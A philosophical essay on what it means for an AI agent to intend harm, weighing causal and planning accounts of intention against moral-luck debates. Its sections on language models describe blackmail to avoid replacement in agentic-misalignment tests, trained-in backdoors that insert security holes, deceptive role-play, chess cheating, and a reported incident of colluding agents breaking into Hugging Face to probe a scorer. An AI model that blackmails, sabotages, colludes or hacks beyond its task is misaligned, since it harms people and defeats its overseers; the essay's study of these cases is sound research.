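An agent can directly intend an outcome that it is unlikely to achieve. Otherwise, an assassin could escape a charge by shooting from very far away. An agent also directly intends the means to its aim. Suppose a recommendation program tries to keep users watching by showing them videos that upset them. If it believes they will keep watching only if they are upset, it directly intends to upset them. If their distress is instead an almost certain side effect of the videos that keep them watching, it intends the distress obliquely.

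Oblique intent matters because the law can treat a side effect as seriously as an aim. In England, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if he realised that his actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious injury. A human landlord could therefore be guilty of murder, even though both causal definitions class the tenant's death as a side effect. Ashton makes an exception for results the agent is trying to avoid. For example, a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will almost certainly die doesn't obliquely intend the death, because it is trying to save him.

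Ashton's account of ulterior intent requires a commitment, which distinguishes an intention from a merely possible plan. This is the difference between the two landlords. But he treats a program as committed as long as it doesn't change between now and the later act, which brings us back to the output definition. On that reading, an unchanging program that would burn a building for 25 already has ulterior intent, provided it can foresee such an offer. Unlike the resolved landlord, the other landlord may meet this condition without having made a decision, simply because his program hasn't changed.

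Ward and colleagues similarly say that an agent is committed to its future decisions because it has chosen a policy. But the caretaker never chose her policy, which includes burning her building if someone threatens her daughter.

Ashton also requires the agent to foresee results, which some programs can't do. A "model-free" reinforcement-learning agent learns which acts tend to earn reward without learning what the acts bring about. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions, and suggests looking for disappointment to test what they aim at. Many of them estimate how much reward to expect from each state. If the estimate falls when an expected payout fails to arrive, this is some evidence that the payout was the aim. But the estimate could also fall when something that usually accompanies reward is missing, so the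 test may confuse an aim with a sign of reward.

### Agents that don't maximise

In *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, Compagno (2024) objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain what people do by assuming that they choose the best option. Following Anscombe, he thinks we should first infer people's aims from their behaviour and only then ask whether they acted rationally.

This difficulty arises in the landlord example. Suppose the landlord burns its building for a payout of 10 in a moment of greed, although by its own values the fire is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. Refraining is already better with nothing held fixed, so the definition implies that the landlord intended nothing by the fire. But people who act against their better judgement still act for a reason, and the landlord obviously wanted the money.

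We could say that the landlord valued money more while it was being greedy. That would restore the intention, but only because we had chosen the values to fit the act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that agents don't have complete probabilities and utilities, and suggest trying their definitions with other decision rules, such as picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test needs no utilities, and would give the right answer if the greedy landlord stopped once it was sure of the money. But their proof that the test finds the agent's real aims also assumes that the agent chooses optimally.

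### "Because of" and "in order to"

Philosophers have long used a similar test without the mathematics. In *Intention and Genocide* (2025), Frances Kamm considers how it could help show whether a state intends to destroy an ethnic group. She asks whether the agent would have any reason to drop or change its plan if the outcome weren't going to happen, even a reason too weak to change what the agent does.

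This can give a different result from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a state makes an attack that brings a military gain it values at 10, kills civilians whose deaths it values at 1, and has a disutility of 2, for a total value of 9. If we compare the attack only with doing nothing, the gain alone is enough to explain it, because doing nothing would be worth 10 if the state got the gain anyway. The deaths then count as a side effect, although the state wants them. But if an equally effective attack that spared the civilians was available, and we add it to the reference set of alternatives, the deaths count as intended. Kamm regards a switch from the sparing attack to the deadly one as good evidence of an intention to kill, so her examples help show which alternatives belong in the set.

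Kamm also thinks the test sometimes finds an intention where there is none. For example, a state might bomb a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die too. Their community would quickly rebuild the factory if it weren't grieving for them. If nobody were going to die, bombing would be pointless and the state would call it off, so the test implies the state intends the deaths. Kamm thinks the state bombs *because* the civilians will die but not *in order to* kill them, much as someone may go on living because he isn't in pain without living in order to avoid pain.

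Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same consequence. Suppose lasting destruction of the factory is worth 10 to the state, the deaths count as −2 and the bombing itself counts as −1, so that bombing is worth 7 overall. If we fix only the initial destruction, the factory is rebuilt and not bombing is worth 0. If we fix only the deaths, not bombing is worth −2. If we fix both, not bombing is worth 8. The pair is therefore a minimal set that makes not bombing at least as good as bombing, so under this definition the state intends the deaths.

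Kamm proposes also asking whether the state would kill the civilians by some easy, safe and undetectable means if the bombs destroyed the factory but the civilians survived. If it wouldn't, she thinks it never intended their deaths. We could represent its refusal by adding a large penalty for targeting civilians. But neither bombing the factory nor leaving it alone would incur the penalty, so the calculation above would stay the same, and the definition would still count the deaths as intended.

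A defender could accept that result. The deaths keep the factory from being rebuilt, which looks like a means to the state's end. On this view, the state intends to kill but refuses to go further because it limits how it will kill. Kamm's example has more force if, as planning theorists think, intending an end involves being disposed to look for another way to achieve it when the first one fails. The state has no such disposition towards the deaths, and neither causal definition requires one.

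### Intentions outside the causal order

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, argue that an intention shouldn't be a variable in a causal model. If someone turns on a heater to warm a room, the temperature seems to explain why the heater is on, while the heater causes the temperature. Adding a variable for the person's intention would create a loop. It would also make the agent part of the mechanism, so we couldn't distinguish what the system does on its own from what someone makes it do.

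One approach uses two copies of a causal model. The first shows what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the second what actually happened. In an "intentional intervention", the agent sets a variable in the second copy based on the outcome in the first. For example, the agent turns on the heater because the room would otherwise have been cold.

This suggests a way to detect an agent. Nothing in the heating system makes the heater respond to the weather. If the heater is nevertheless on in bad weather and off in good, and the room is always warm, someone is probably controlling it. But this inference depends on the causal model being correct, because an overlooked thermostat would produce the same pattern.

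Compagno and Zennaro test what an agent wants by changing the effects of its act. Smoking, for example, causes both pleasure and lung damage. If a smoker stops when cigarettes no longer give her pleasure, but carries on when they no longer harm her lungs, she smokes for pleasure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would agree, but Compagno and Zennaro don't need to assume that she is rational or doing what is best for her.

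Their objection about loops doesn't apply to Ward and colleagues, whom they include among those who model intentions inside the causal system, because Ward and colleagues define their graphs as having no loops. The landlord's decision depends on the offer it has seen and on what it *expects* a fire to bring, so the later payout doesn't have to cause the fire.

The new approach also has trouble with the landlord example. In its basic form, the agent's act depends only on what one effect would have been without the agent's intervention. Without a fire, the landlord gets no insurance money whether the offer is 10 or 100, so the approach must give the same act in both cases. But the landlord burns the building in only one of them. To represent the landlord's threshold, we would have to let the act depend on the offer as well.

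Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal structure, although they say later work could relax this. The assumption excludes the woman who stabs her uncle without knowing that he is already dead. Their method also starts from records of a system in which an agent may already have intervened. If the resolved landlord has petrol in the basement and is waiting for a better offer, the records contain no fire for the method to explain.

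## Telling intention from capacity in language models

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. A computer picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text can include commands that send emails or run programs, the model can act as well as write. We can ask whether it can do something harmful, how often it does so under stated conditions, and whether it acts in order to cause the harm.

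The first two questions are about what *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) calls capability and propensity. A model that tries to stop people from shutting it down, without knowing which commands would work, has the propensity but not the capability. Another model might be able to block a shutdown but do so only when a researcher tells it to.

Two systems can have the same propensity but different aims. Suppose two email assistants each send a threatening letter in 5 of 100 trials. One does so because it learned from crime novels how letters about debts tend to continue, and the other is trying to frighten the debtor into paying. If they found out that the debtor had already paid, the second would have no reason to send the letter, but the first might send it anyway.

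### Measuring what a model tends to do

Tests of AI systems have mostly measured capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that capability explains only part of their behaviour. A system skilled enough to assign staff to tasks well may still do it badly because some tendency distorts its decisions. The paper measures four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on its tasks, and the differences were predictable from the propensities.

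*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places propensities on a scale from −3 to +3 and suggests moving a model along it with system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. If instructions can do that, a propensity score describes the model under particular instructions.

Probabilities also cause trouble for the output definition, which assumes that an agent does one thing on each input. A language model gives each possible next word w a score z(w), and converts the scores into probabilities:

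p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v))

The sum runs over every word v in the model's vocabulary. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every word has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a user asked for a soup recipe and the model gave each of the 50 words in a ransom note a probability of one in a million, the note would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero.

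If Versions 1 and 2 require only that the model *might* produce the harmful act, every language model intends every harm that a text can do. An operator could avoid this result by always taking the most probable word, since harmful text would then hardly ever follow a harmless request. But it would be strange if she could change what the model intends without changing the model.

We could instead require the harmful act to have some minimum probability, such as 1%. Versions 1 and 2 would then be tests of propensity. But the earlier example of the landlord and the caretaker, who burn their buildings in response to the same letter, shows that agents with the same propensity can have different intentions.

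### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments by Lynch and colleagues. In the best known of them, a model handles the email of an invented company. It reads that an executive is about to replace it, and also that he is having an affair. The experimenters check whether it threatens to reveal the affair unless he calls off the replacement. Fortune (2025) gave these rates:

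| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These models were able to write a blackmail threat, and under these conditions they usually did. Their aim depends partly on whether they took the situation to be real. In a further experiment, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

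If the model had only been playing along with an obvious story, we might expect fewer threats in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but there were more. However, the experimenters didn't randomly assign the model's conclusion about the situation, so something else may have led it both to write that the situation was real and to make a threat. For example, playing a role more fully could make both statements more likely. Or the model may have behaved better when it thought someone was evaluating it.

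The executive doesn't exist, so no reply in the test harmed anyone. But a language model responds only to the text it receives, so if a real company's emails matched the invented ones word for word, the model would send threats at the same rate, and a real man would receive them. Version 1 therefore implies that the older models intend blackmail. Version 2 implies the same if R includes emails like these, as does Version 3 if the model chose the threat because it would put pressure on the executive. Revealing the affair is a separate harm, which the model hopes to avoid by making the threat. Whether it intends to reveal the affair if he refuses depends on whether it has already decided to.

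All of this would also be true while the same model was helping someone with soup. The model would then be like the caretaker sweeping her stairs before any letter has come, because it would not have read the emails and would have no plan about the executive.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic also found that training on prompts very similar to the test can greatly reduce the blackmail rate without improving behaviour in a separate assessment. Likewise, the landlord would pass an inspection if someone taught it to refuse at exactly the payouts the inspector offers.

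*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had the same limitation. It tested whether prompting models to reason about ethics in a particular way would make harmful acts rarer, using a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario based on the 2025 experiments. No model acted harmfully even without the new prompts, so there was no harmful behavior to reduce. The models plainly refused to spy, and the less clear replies to the blackmail scenario were mostly refusals cut off by a length limit. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

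In a follow-up to the blackmail study, Anthropic searched a broad range of simulated workplaces for harmful behaviour. It found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for someone else. Such a search shows that some inputs lead to harm, which is all Version 1 requires, but it doesn't show how often those inputs occur in ordinary work.

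### Reflexes and plans

In an older experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. At the time, many people took this as a model of how an AI system might hide a harmful aim.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether such a model deceives strategically or only has a conditioned reflex, as follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested. They borrow a classification of deception from animal research. A stick insect misleads birds just by its shape. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, a response that depends on its surroundings but is still instinctive. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent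 to believe.

A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden is harder to classify. It may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that is some evidence that the whining is a conditioned response.

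We could test the coding model similarly by giving the year as 2024 in the prompt and adding that the code is for a printed textbook and nobody will ever run it. A model that intended sabotage would have no reason to insert a security hole, but one acting on reflex would insert it anyway. However, as in Ward and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the added sentence changes the input as well as the usefulness of the act, so it could also affect what a reflex produces.

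| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models in the blackmail test | Intend it | Intend it, if R includes such emails | Intend it, if they chose the threat for the pressure it would apply |
| Newer Claude models | Probably intend it, since some untested input might still work | Don't intend it, if R is only the published test | Don't intend it, for the same R |
| Models with a trained-in trigger | Intend the security hole | Intend it, if R includes the trigger | Don't intend it, if the response is a reflex |

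Only Version 3 distinguishes a reflex from a plan, and we can't tell from rates of harmful behaviour which one we are observing.

### What the chimps' trainers missed

People easily see aims where there are none. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic film of moving triangles and circles, in which viewers saw characters chasing each other and escaping. Summerfield and colleagues think some research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers wouldn't want, has made a similar mistake.

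"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they didn't work out how often she would produce a suitable pair of signs by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced sequences of up to 16 signs, the longest of which begged for an orange. Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

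In a well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computers, and lied to him that it was blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested the website and had to operate it because the model couldn't browse the web. Without the full transcript, we can't tell how much of the lie was also the researcher's idea.

Missing comparisons are another problem. In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects when instructed to. This shows that they can underperform on purpose, but a model that simply follows instructions would do the same. In another, the model o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating, but the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

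The cover story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend a particular dessert and then reads that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues say that many experiments have the same structure, but with a conflict between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown.

Critics of the blackmail test object that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and left it no other way to reach its goal. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this in their supplementary material. The objection is a good reason not to treat the 96% blackmail rate as a forecast of what models will do in offices. It is weaker against the claim that the models chose blackmail as a means, because a person who resorts to blackmail only when nothing else will work still intends it.

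### Playing a part

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster one night and a dictator the next. The actor's character may intend to kill a rival, but the actor doesn't. If a model treats its prompt as a script, the intention we seem to find may belong only to the character it is playing.

Smith and colleagues looked for evidence of this in MASK, a set of prompts that other researchers wrote to measure lying. In one prompt, the model is a secret agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether MASK prompts were likely to appear in real use, and most of the models rated them much less plausible than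 prompts from real users. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

This gives us a reason to doubt that the secret agent's lie was an attempt to deceive anyone. It isn't conclusive, because asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may make it notice something it had overlooked.

Prompts can change beliefs as well. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just obeying instructions. When it played the MASK characters, asking it to stop role-playing almost always got it to answer as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken rather than lying when it said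 it was Qwen.

This is a problem for any definition that bases an agent's current intentions on what it would do given another input. When the insurer raises its offer, the landlord's values and most of its beliefs stay the same, but a new prompt may change a language model's beliefs and perhaps also whose aims it acts on. "It would blackmail him if it read those emails" may therefore be closer to a claim about what an actor would do in another play than to one about what the landlord would do at a payout of 25.

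The comparison with actors has limits, however. A model that sends a threat through a working email account does the same harm whether or not it is playing a part. An actor who learns that a prop gun is loaded stops the scene. If the model kept looking for ways to frighten the executive after learning that he was real, a functionalist would have little reason to attribute the aim only to the character.

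### Whether sampling rules out intention

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no intentions of their own, so there are none to mistake for a character's. He holds that an agent can make commitments only if it has states that mean something to it and can take its acts as its own. We can read the temperature from a thermometer that shows 22°C, but the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. The model computes probabilities, a random procedure picks a word, and nothing considers the alternatives and settles on one.

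His main conclusion is about moral responsibility, but the argument would also rule out intentions in the planning sense, which are commitments. He replies to functionalists that equivalent input-output behaviour doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it.

A functionalist can agree with Block, who used the example of a machine that looks up all its responses to argue that the right inputs and outputs aren't enough. The functionalist looks for an inner state that represents the harm, guides the model's choice of means, and changes when the model learns that a means has failed. Keshet would say that even such a state might mean nothing to the model. The functionalist would ask what else a state has to do, beyond playing that role, to mean something to a system. They disagree about what it is for a state to be about something, and measuring more models won't settle that.

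Sampling words at random doesn't rule out an intention. A woman who intends to pay a bill today can toss a coin to decide which card to use. Similarly, a model that chooses at random between "pay by Friday" and "pay before the weekend" may still have planned to demand payment. An operator can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, which surely wouldn't give the model intentions if it had none before.

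Keshet adds that training teaches a model to predict human text, and that sampling happens only afterwards. This is true of the first stage of training. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The results of such a model's outputs have therefore helped to shape how it works, though this doesn't prove that it has aims.

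He also observes that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two. This is good evidence against a commitment that lasts across conversations, but it doesn't settle whether a model can form a commitment and keep it within a single long task.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can test whether anything inside a model plays part of an intention's role by doing what the engineer did with the landlord's −20. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

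Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" in the model before it had written the first word of the second line of a rhyming couplet. A model that looked only one word ahead would have to reach the end of the line and then find a word that both rhymed and made sense. When they suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although this doesn't rhyme.

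So the model represents how the line will end, and this affects the words it produces before then. That is close to what Version 3 requires, except that the outcome is a rhyme rather than a harm. It also answers the claim that a program that produces one word at a time can't be working towards a later one.

The finding is evidence for only some of the features of an intention in Bratman's sense. The rhyme word does seem to pose a problem about means, since the model has to find a sentence that ends with it. Whether the model has settled on that word is less clear, because Lindsey and colleagues found that it could represent more than one candidate at once, like a poet who is still deciding. The plan also lasts for only one line, so the couplet doesn't show whether the model would reject an attractive phrase because it conflicted with an ending chosen three verses earlier.

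This also doesn't show that the models in the blackmail test had a similar representation of the executive giving in, but researchers could look for one. If they found it, and suppressing that representation made the threat disappear, that would be better evidence of an aim than any number of threatening emails.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

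The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

There was no doubt about what the agents had done, but the explanation of why they did it changed. In the early account, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they say they think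 the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

AI systems labeled the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
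| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two motives, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered more. When the AI systems picked a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and say the two motives were often hard to separate. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason.

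The agents' beliefs support this reading. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little hope of finding a solution to steal. They had also worked out what the flags must be without breaking into anything. But like the woman who stabs her dead uncle, they were acting on a false belief. They thought OpenAI's scorer would check how they had got the flags. It didn't, so the flags alone would have been enough to pass.

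All three versions imply that the agents that attacked intended the break-in, as long as R includes their situation and, for Version 3, they chose it as a means. One agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It held back because this wasn't part of its task and seemed ethically risky, but it kept using stolen passwords. On Version 3, it intended to break in but not to damage the company. Another agent recognised the activity as malicious and took no part in the attack, so we can't assume that every run of the same model had the same intention.

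Some of the agents' behaviour also looks like commitment in the planning sense. One agent promised to carry out an experiment for the others that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, and then tried to put it off. When another agent pressed it to keep its word, the first wrote that "continuity and fairness" counted in favour of going ahead. It apparently decided to run the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did. If Keshet is right, the agent was only using the language of commitment. But a promise that still influenced the agent after it had a reason to back out was playing part of the role that Bratman gives to intentions.

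Most of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote while reasoning. Smith and colleagues think such reasoning is a useful guide to current models' aims, but warn that it doesn't always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. The agents' reasons were also often vague. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and seemed to hope they would find something interesting.

An agent's response when a means fails is also evidence of what it intends. One agent that coordinated many of the others hoped that Hugging Face's network was connected to the software it had to break into. It sent agents to look, and after they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if the attack was only a means to something else. But the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

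A better test would be to put new copies of the agents in a sealed imitation of the same situation, give some the scorer's code and others the solutions, and see which group still attacked. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model because they had no way to run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

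## Blame for what an agent would have done

Suppose one of OpenAI's agents finished its task just before the others began passing messages about Hugging Face. It took no part in the attack, but would have joined if it had read the messages. On the output definition, this agent intended the attack. If the capacity objection is right, it didn't, but we might still think it no better than the agents that joined. People also ask whether to blame one another for what they would have done, and philosophers discuss this question under the heading of moral luck.

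### Luck in circumstances

Nagel's *Moral Luck* starts from the idea that people don't deserve blame for what they can't control. A man who breaks a vase because someone pushed him isn't to blame. But what people do also depends on luck in ways we don't usually accept as an excuse. An officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. And someone who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930.

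Nagel calls this luck in one's circumstances. He thinks most ordinary citizens of Nazi Germany were culpable for how they behaved under the regime. Some people in other countries would have behaved just as badly, but they "simply did not and therefore are not similarly culpable". Nagel admits that this may seem irrational. Yet he doesn't think we can give up the idea that people are to blame only for what they control, because we find it convincing in each new case. If we apply it consistently, we can blame people for almost nothing.

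The issue also came up when Oskar Groening, who had counted money taken from prisoners at Auschwitz, went on trial in Lüneburg. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Luck of Oskar Groening* discusses whether we should take into account his bad luck in having the chance to join the SS.

We can also judge people for what they are like. According to Nagel, we condemn an envious man as envious even if he congratulates his rival warmly. So we might think badly of the emigrant for being easily led without blaming him as we would an officer.

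### Zimmerman's assassins

Michael Zimmerman thinks the emigrant and the officer are equally blameworthy. Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, describes Zimmerman's example of two assassins. George shoots and kills his target. Georg would have done the same, but a truck blocks his line of sight. Zimmerman thinks the truck makes no difference to how blameworthy Georg is. Applied to the emigrant, his argument goes as follows:

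1. If two people differ only because of things outside their control, they are equally blameworthy.
2. If the emigrant had stayed in Germany, he would have freely served as a camp officer.
3. So he differs from a man who stayed and served only because of things outside their control.
4. So the two men are equally blameworthy.
5. The man who served is very blameworthy.
6. So the emigrant is very blameworthy.

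Zimmerman defends step 1 by appealing to fairness. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, replies that we can treat both men fairly by holding them to the same standard, under which people are blameworthy only for what actually happens.

Someone could also accept step 4 and conclude that neither man deserves much blame, since the emigrant never hurt anyone. To avoid this, Zimmerman needs a reason to think the emigrant is as bad as the officer, and his reason is that the emigrant would have freely served. He doesn't say that the emigrant is to blame *for* anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that, on this kind of view, only a successful murderer is responsible for a death, but a failed one can be equally blameworthy.

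Zimmerman's view differs from the output definition in that he can accept that the emigrant never intended to serve, and can also allow for excuses. The nurse would inject poison if a colleague mislabelled it, but isn't blameworthy for that, because a nurse who actually did so in good faith wouldn't be blameworthy either.

Hanna's main counterexample is Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing that. On Zimmerman's view, he seems to be as culpable as if he had broken his promise. Zimmerman could reply that what Jimmy would do counts only if he can't control whether he drives past while it's open. But then Jimmy would become culpable if the McDonald's closed down, because he could no longer control this, and his culpability would again depend on luck.

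Hanna suggests that Georg seems as bad as George partly because he is bent on killing and the truck interferes with his plan, whereas the emigrant had no plans about camps. The resolved landlord and the other landlord differ in the same way. So our reluctance to let Georg off may come from his actual intention. If it does, that reluctance gives us no reason to blame the emigrant.

Hartman objects that there are endless situations in which any of us would do wrong, so Zimmerman's view may make everyone infinitely blameworthy. Zimmerman says it "opens up the floodgates". What people actually did would then hardly affect how blameworthy they were, which would remove one reason to behave well.

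Blame also communicates protest. In another of Hartman's examples, Charles has never gambled recklessly and thinks it would be wrong to, but if he lost his job he would gamble away his savings. Suppose his wife, Jan, knows this and resents him for it. Hartman thinks Jan has nothing to protest, because Charles hasn't gambled the savings away, doesn't intend to and doesn't think it would be acceptable. She could still reasonably ask him to move the savings into an account that needs both their signatures.

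Step 2 may also be false. If nothing determines free choices in advance, there may be no fact about what the emigrant would have freely done, only about what he would probably have done. Zimmerman suggests that if Georg was 99% likely to shoot, then either he is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna objects with a case in which Georg gets a clear view and decides not to shoot. Georg was still 99% likely to shoot, but he obviously isn't 99% as responsible as George.

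What an agent would have done also depends on what we hold fixed about them. In the London Review of Books' *Moral Luck*, a left-wing writer with a Kurdish father says she is sure she wouldn't have been a Nazi, because the Nazis wouldn't have wanted her. If we imagine her with a different father and different politics, it is less clear that we are still asking about her.

There is less doubt about what the landlord would do, because we can run its program with an offer of 25 and find out. But the landlord had no more control over its values than over its offers, and Zimmerman extends his view to this kind of luck. In Hartman's example, timid Henry walks away from an insult, but on this view he is also blameworthy, because he would have hit the man if his upbringing had made him hot-tempered. By the same reasoning, we would have to ask what the landlord would do if someone had written a different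 number instead of −20. Every landlord would then be equally blameworthy, including one that would never trade its tenant's life for money.

### An act as well as an intention

According to Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, English law doesn't punish intention alone. A woman who decides to wound her neighbour isn't punished unless she begins to carry out her decision. One reason is that she may still change her mind.

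An act can be a crime even if the intended harm never happens. A trespasser who enters a building intending to steal is guilty of burglary even if he finds nothing to take. Carrying a stone counts as carrying an offensive weapon only if the carrier means to injure someone with it. To convict someone of an attempt, the prosecution must prove that she intended to commit the offence and did something "more than merely preparatory" towards it.

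If the resolved landlord were a person, buying petrol and waiting for a better offer would probably count as mere preparation, while lighting a match in the basement would probably be an attempt, even if a draught blew it out. Luck still affects the punishment. Nagel points out that the penalty for attempted murder is lower than for murder, so a gunman's sentence can depend on whether a bird flew into the path of his bullet.

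Duff thinks the core of the concept of intention is acting in order to bring something about, and that we should explain intentions for the future in terms of it, whereas planning theorists usually start with the plan. Like Levy, Duff points to unplanned acts, such as picking up an old man's dropped shopping. Our only reason to say that the helper decided subconsciously would be that we had already seen that her act was intended.

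He adds that we can't ask whether someone acted intentionally without specifying a description of the act. For example, a visitor who doesn't know that a baby is asleep may ring the doorbell intentionally but wake the baby unintentionally.

If Duff is right, we should start with an action and ask what the agent did it for. At a payout of 5, the landlord has done nothing that anyone could call burning its building. Duff's account also suggests that an agent can intend harm without having planned it. A language model might send a threat to frighten someone, even if it had no such aim before reading the email it was answering.

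### What the output definition would make criminal

Suppose a legislature kept the act requirement but told courts to apply Version 1 of the output definition whenever an offence mentions intent. Many innocent people would become criminals:

| What someone does | Actual aim | Why Version 1 makes it a crime |
|---|---|---|
| A hiker carries a stone home | To put it in his garden | He would throw it at a driver who ran over his dog |
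| A homeless woman shelters in an empty shop | To keep dry | She would steal food if she were hungry enough |
| A tourist carries a kitchen knife back from a shop | To cut bread | He would stab a man he found attacking his wife, even after the man gave up |

Courts would convict fewer people under Version 2, but the hiker couldn't know whether he was breaking the law until a court decided which inputs were relevant.

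If the legislature dropped the act requirement as well, nearly everyone would be guilty of murder. Nobody could avoid punishment by behaving well, so the threat of punishment would no longer deter anyone. Hartman also mentions Bill Wringe's argument against punishing people in advance. On Wringe's view, the state punishes wrongdoers to tell them that they did wrong, in the hope that they will feel remorse. But someone who takes in this message before committing a crime won't commit it, so the state will have punished an innocent person.

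### Precaution without blame

Jimmy can take a different route without blaming himself, and a hospital can have two nurses check every syringe without suspecting either of wanting to kill anyone. We can take precautions against what an agent would do, or is able to do, whether or not it intends it.

A rough rule is to restrain an agent if

p × q × h > c

where p is the chance that the dangerous situation arises, q is the chance that the agent does the harm in that situation, h is the size of the harm, and c is the cost of the restraint, including its cost to the agent. The rule assumes that the restraint works, and it doesn't mention intention.

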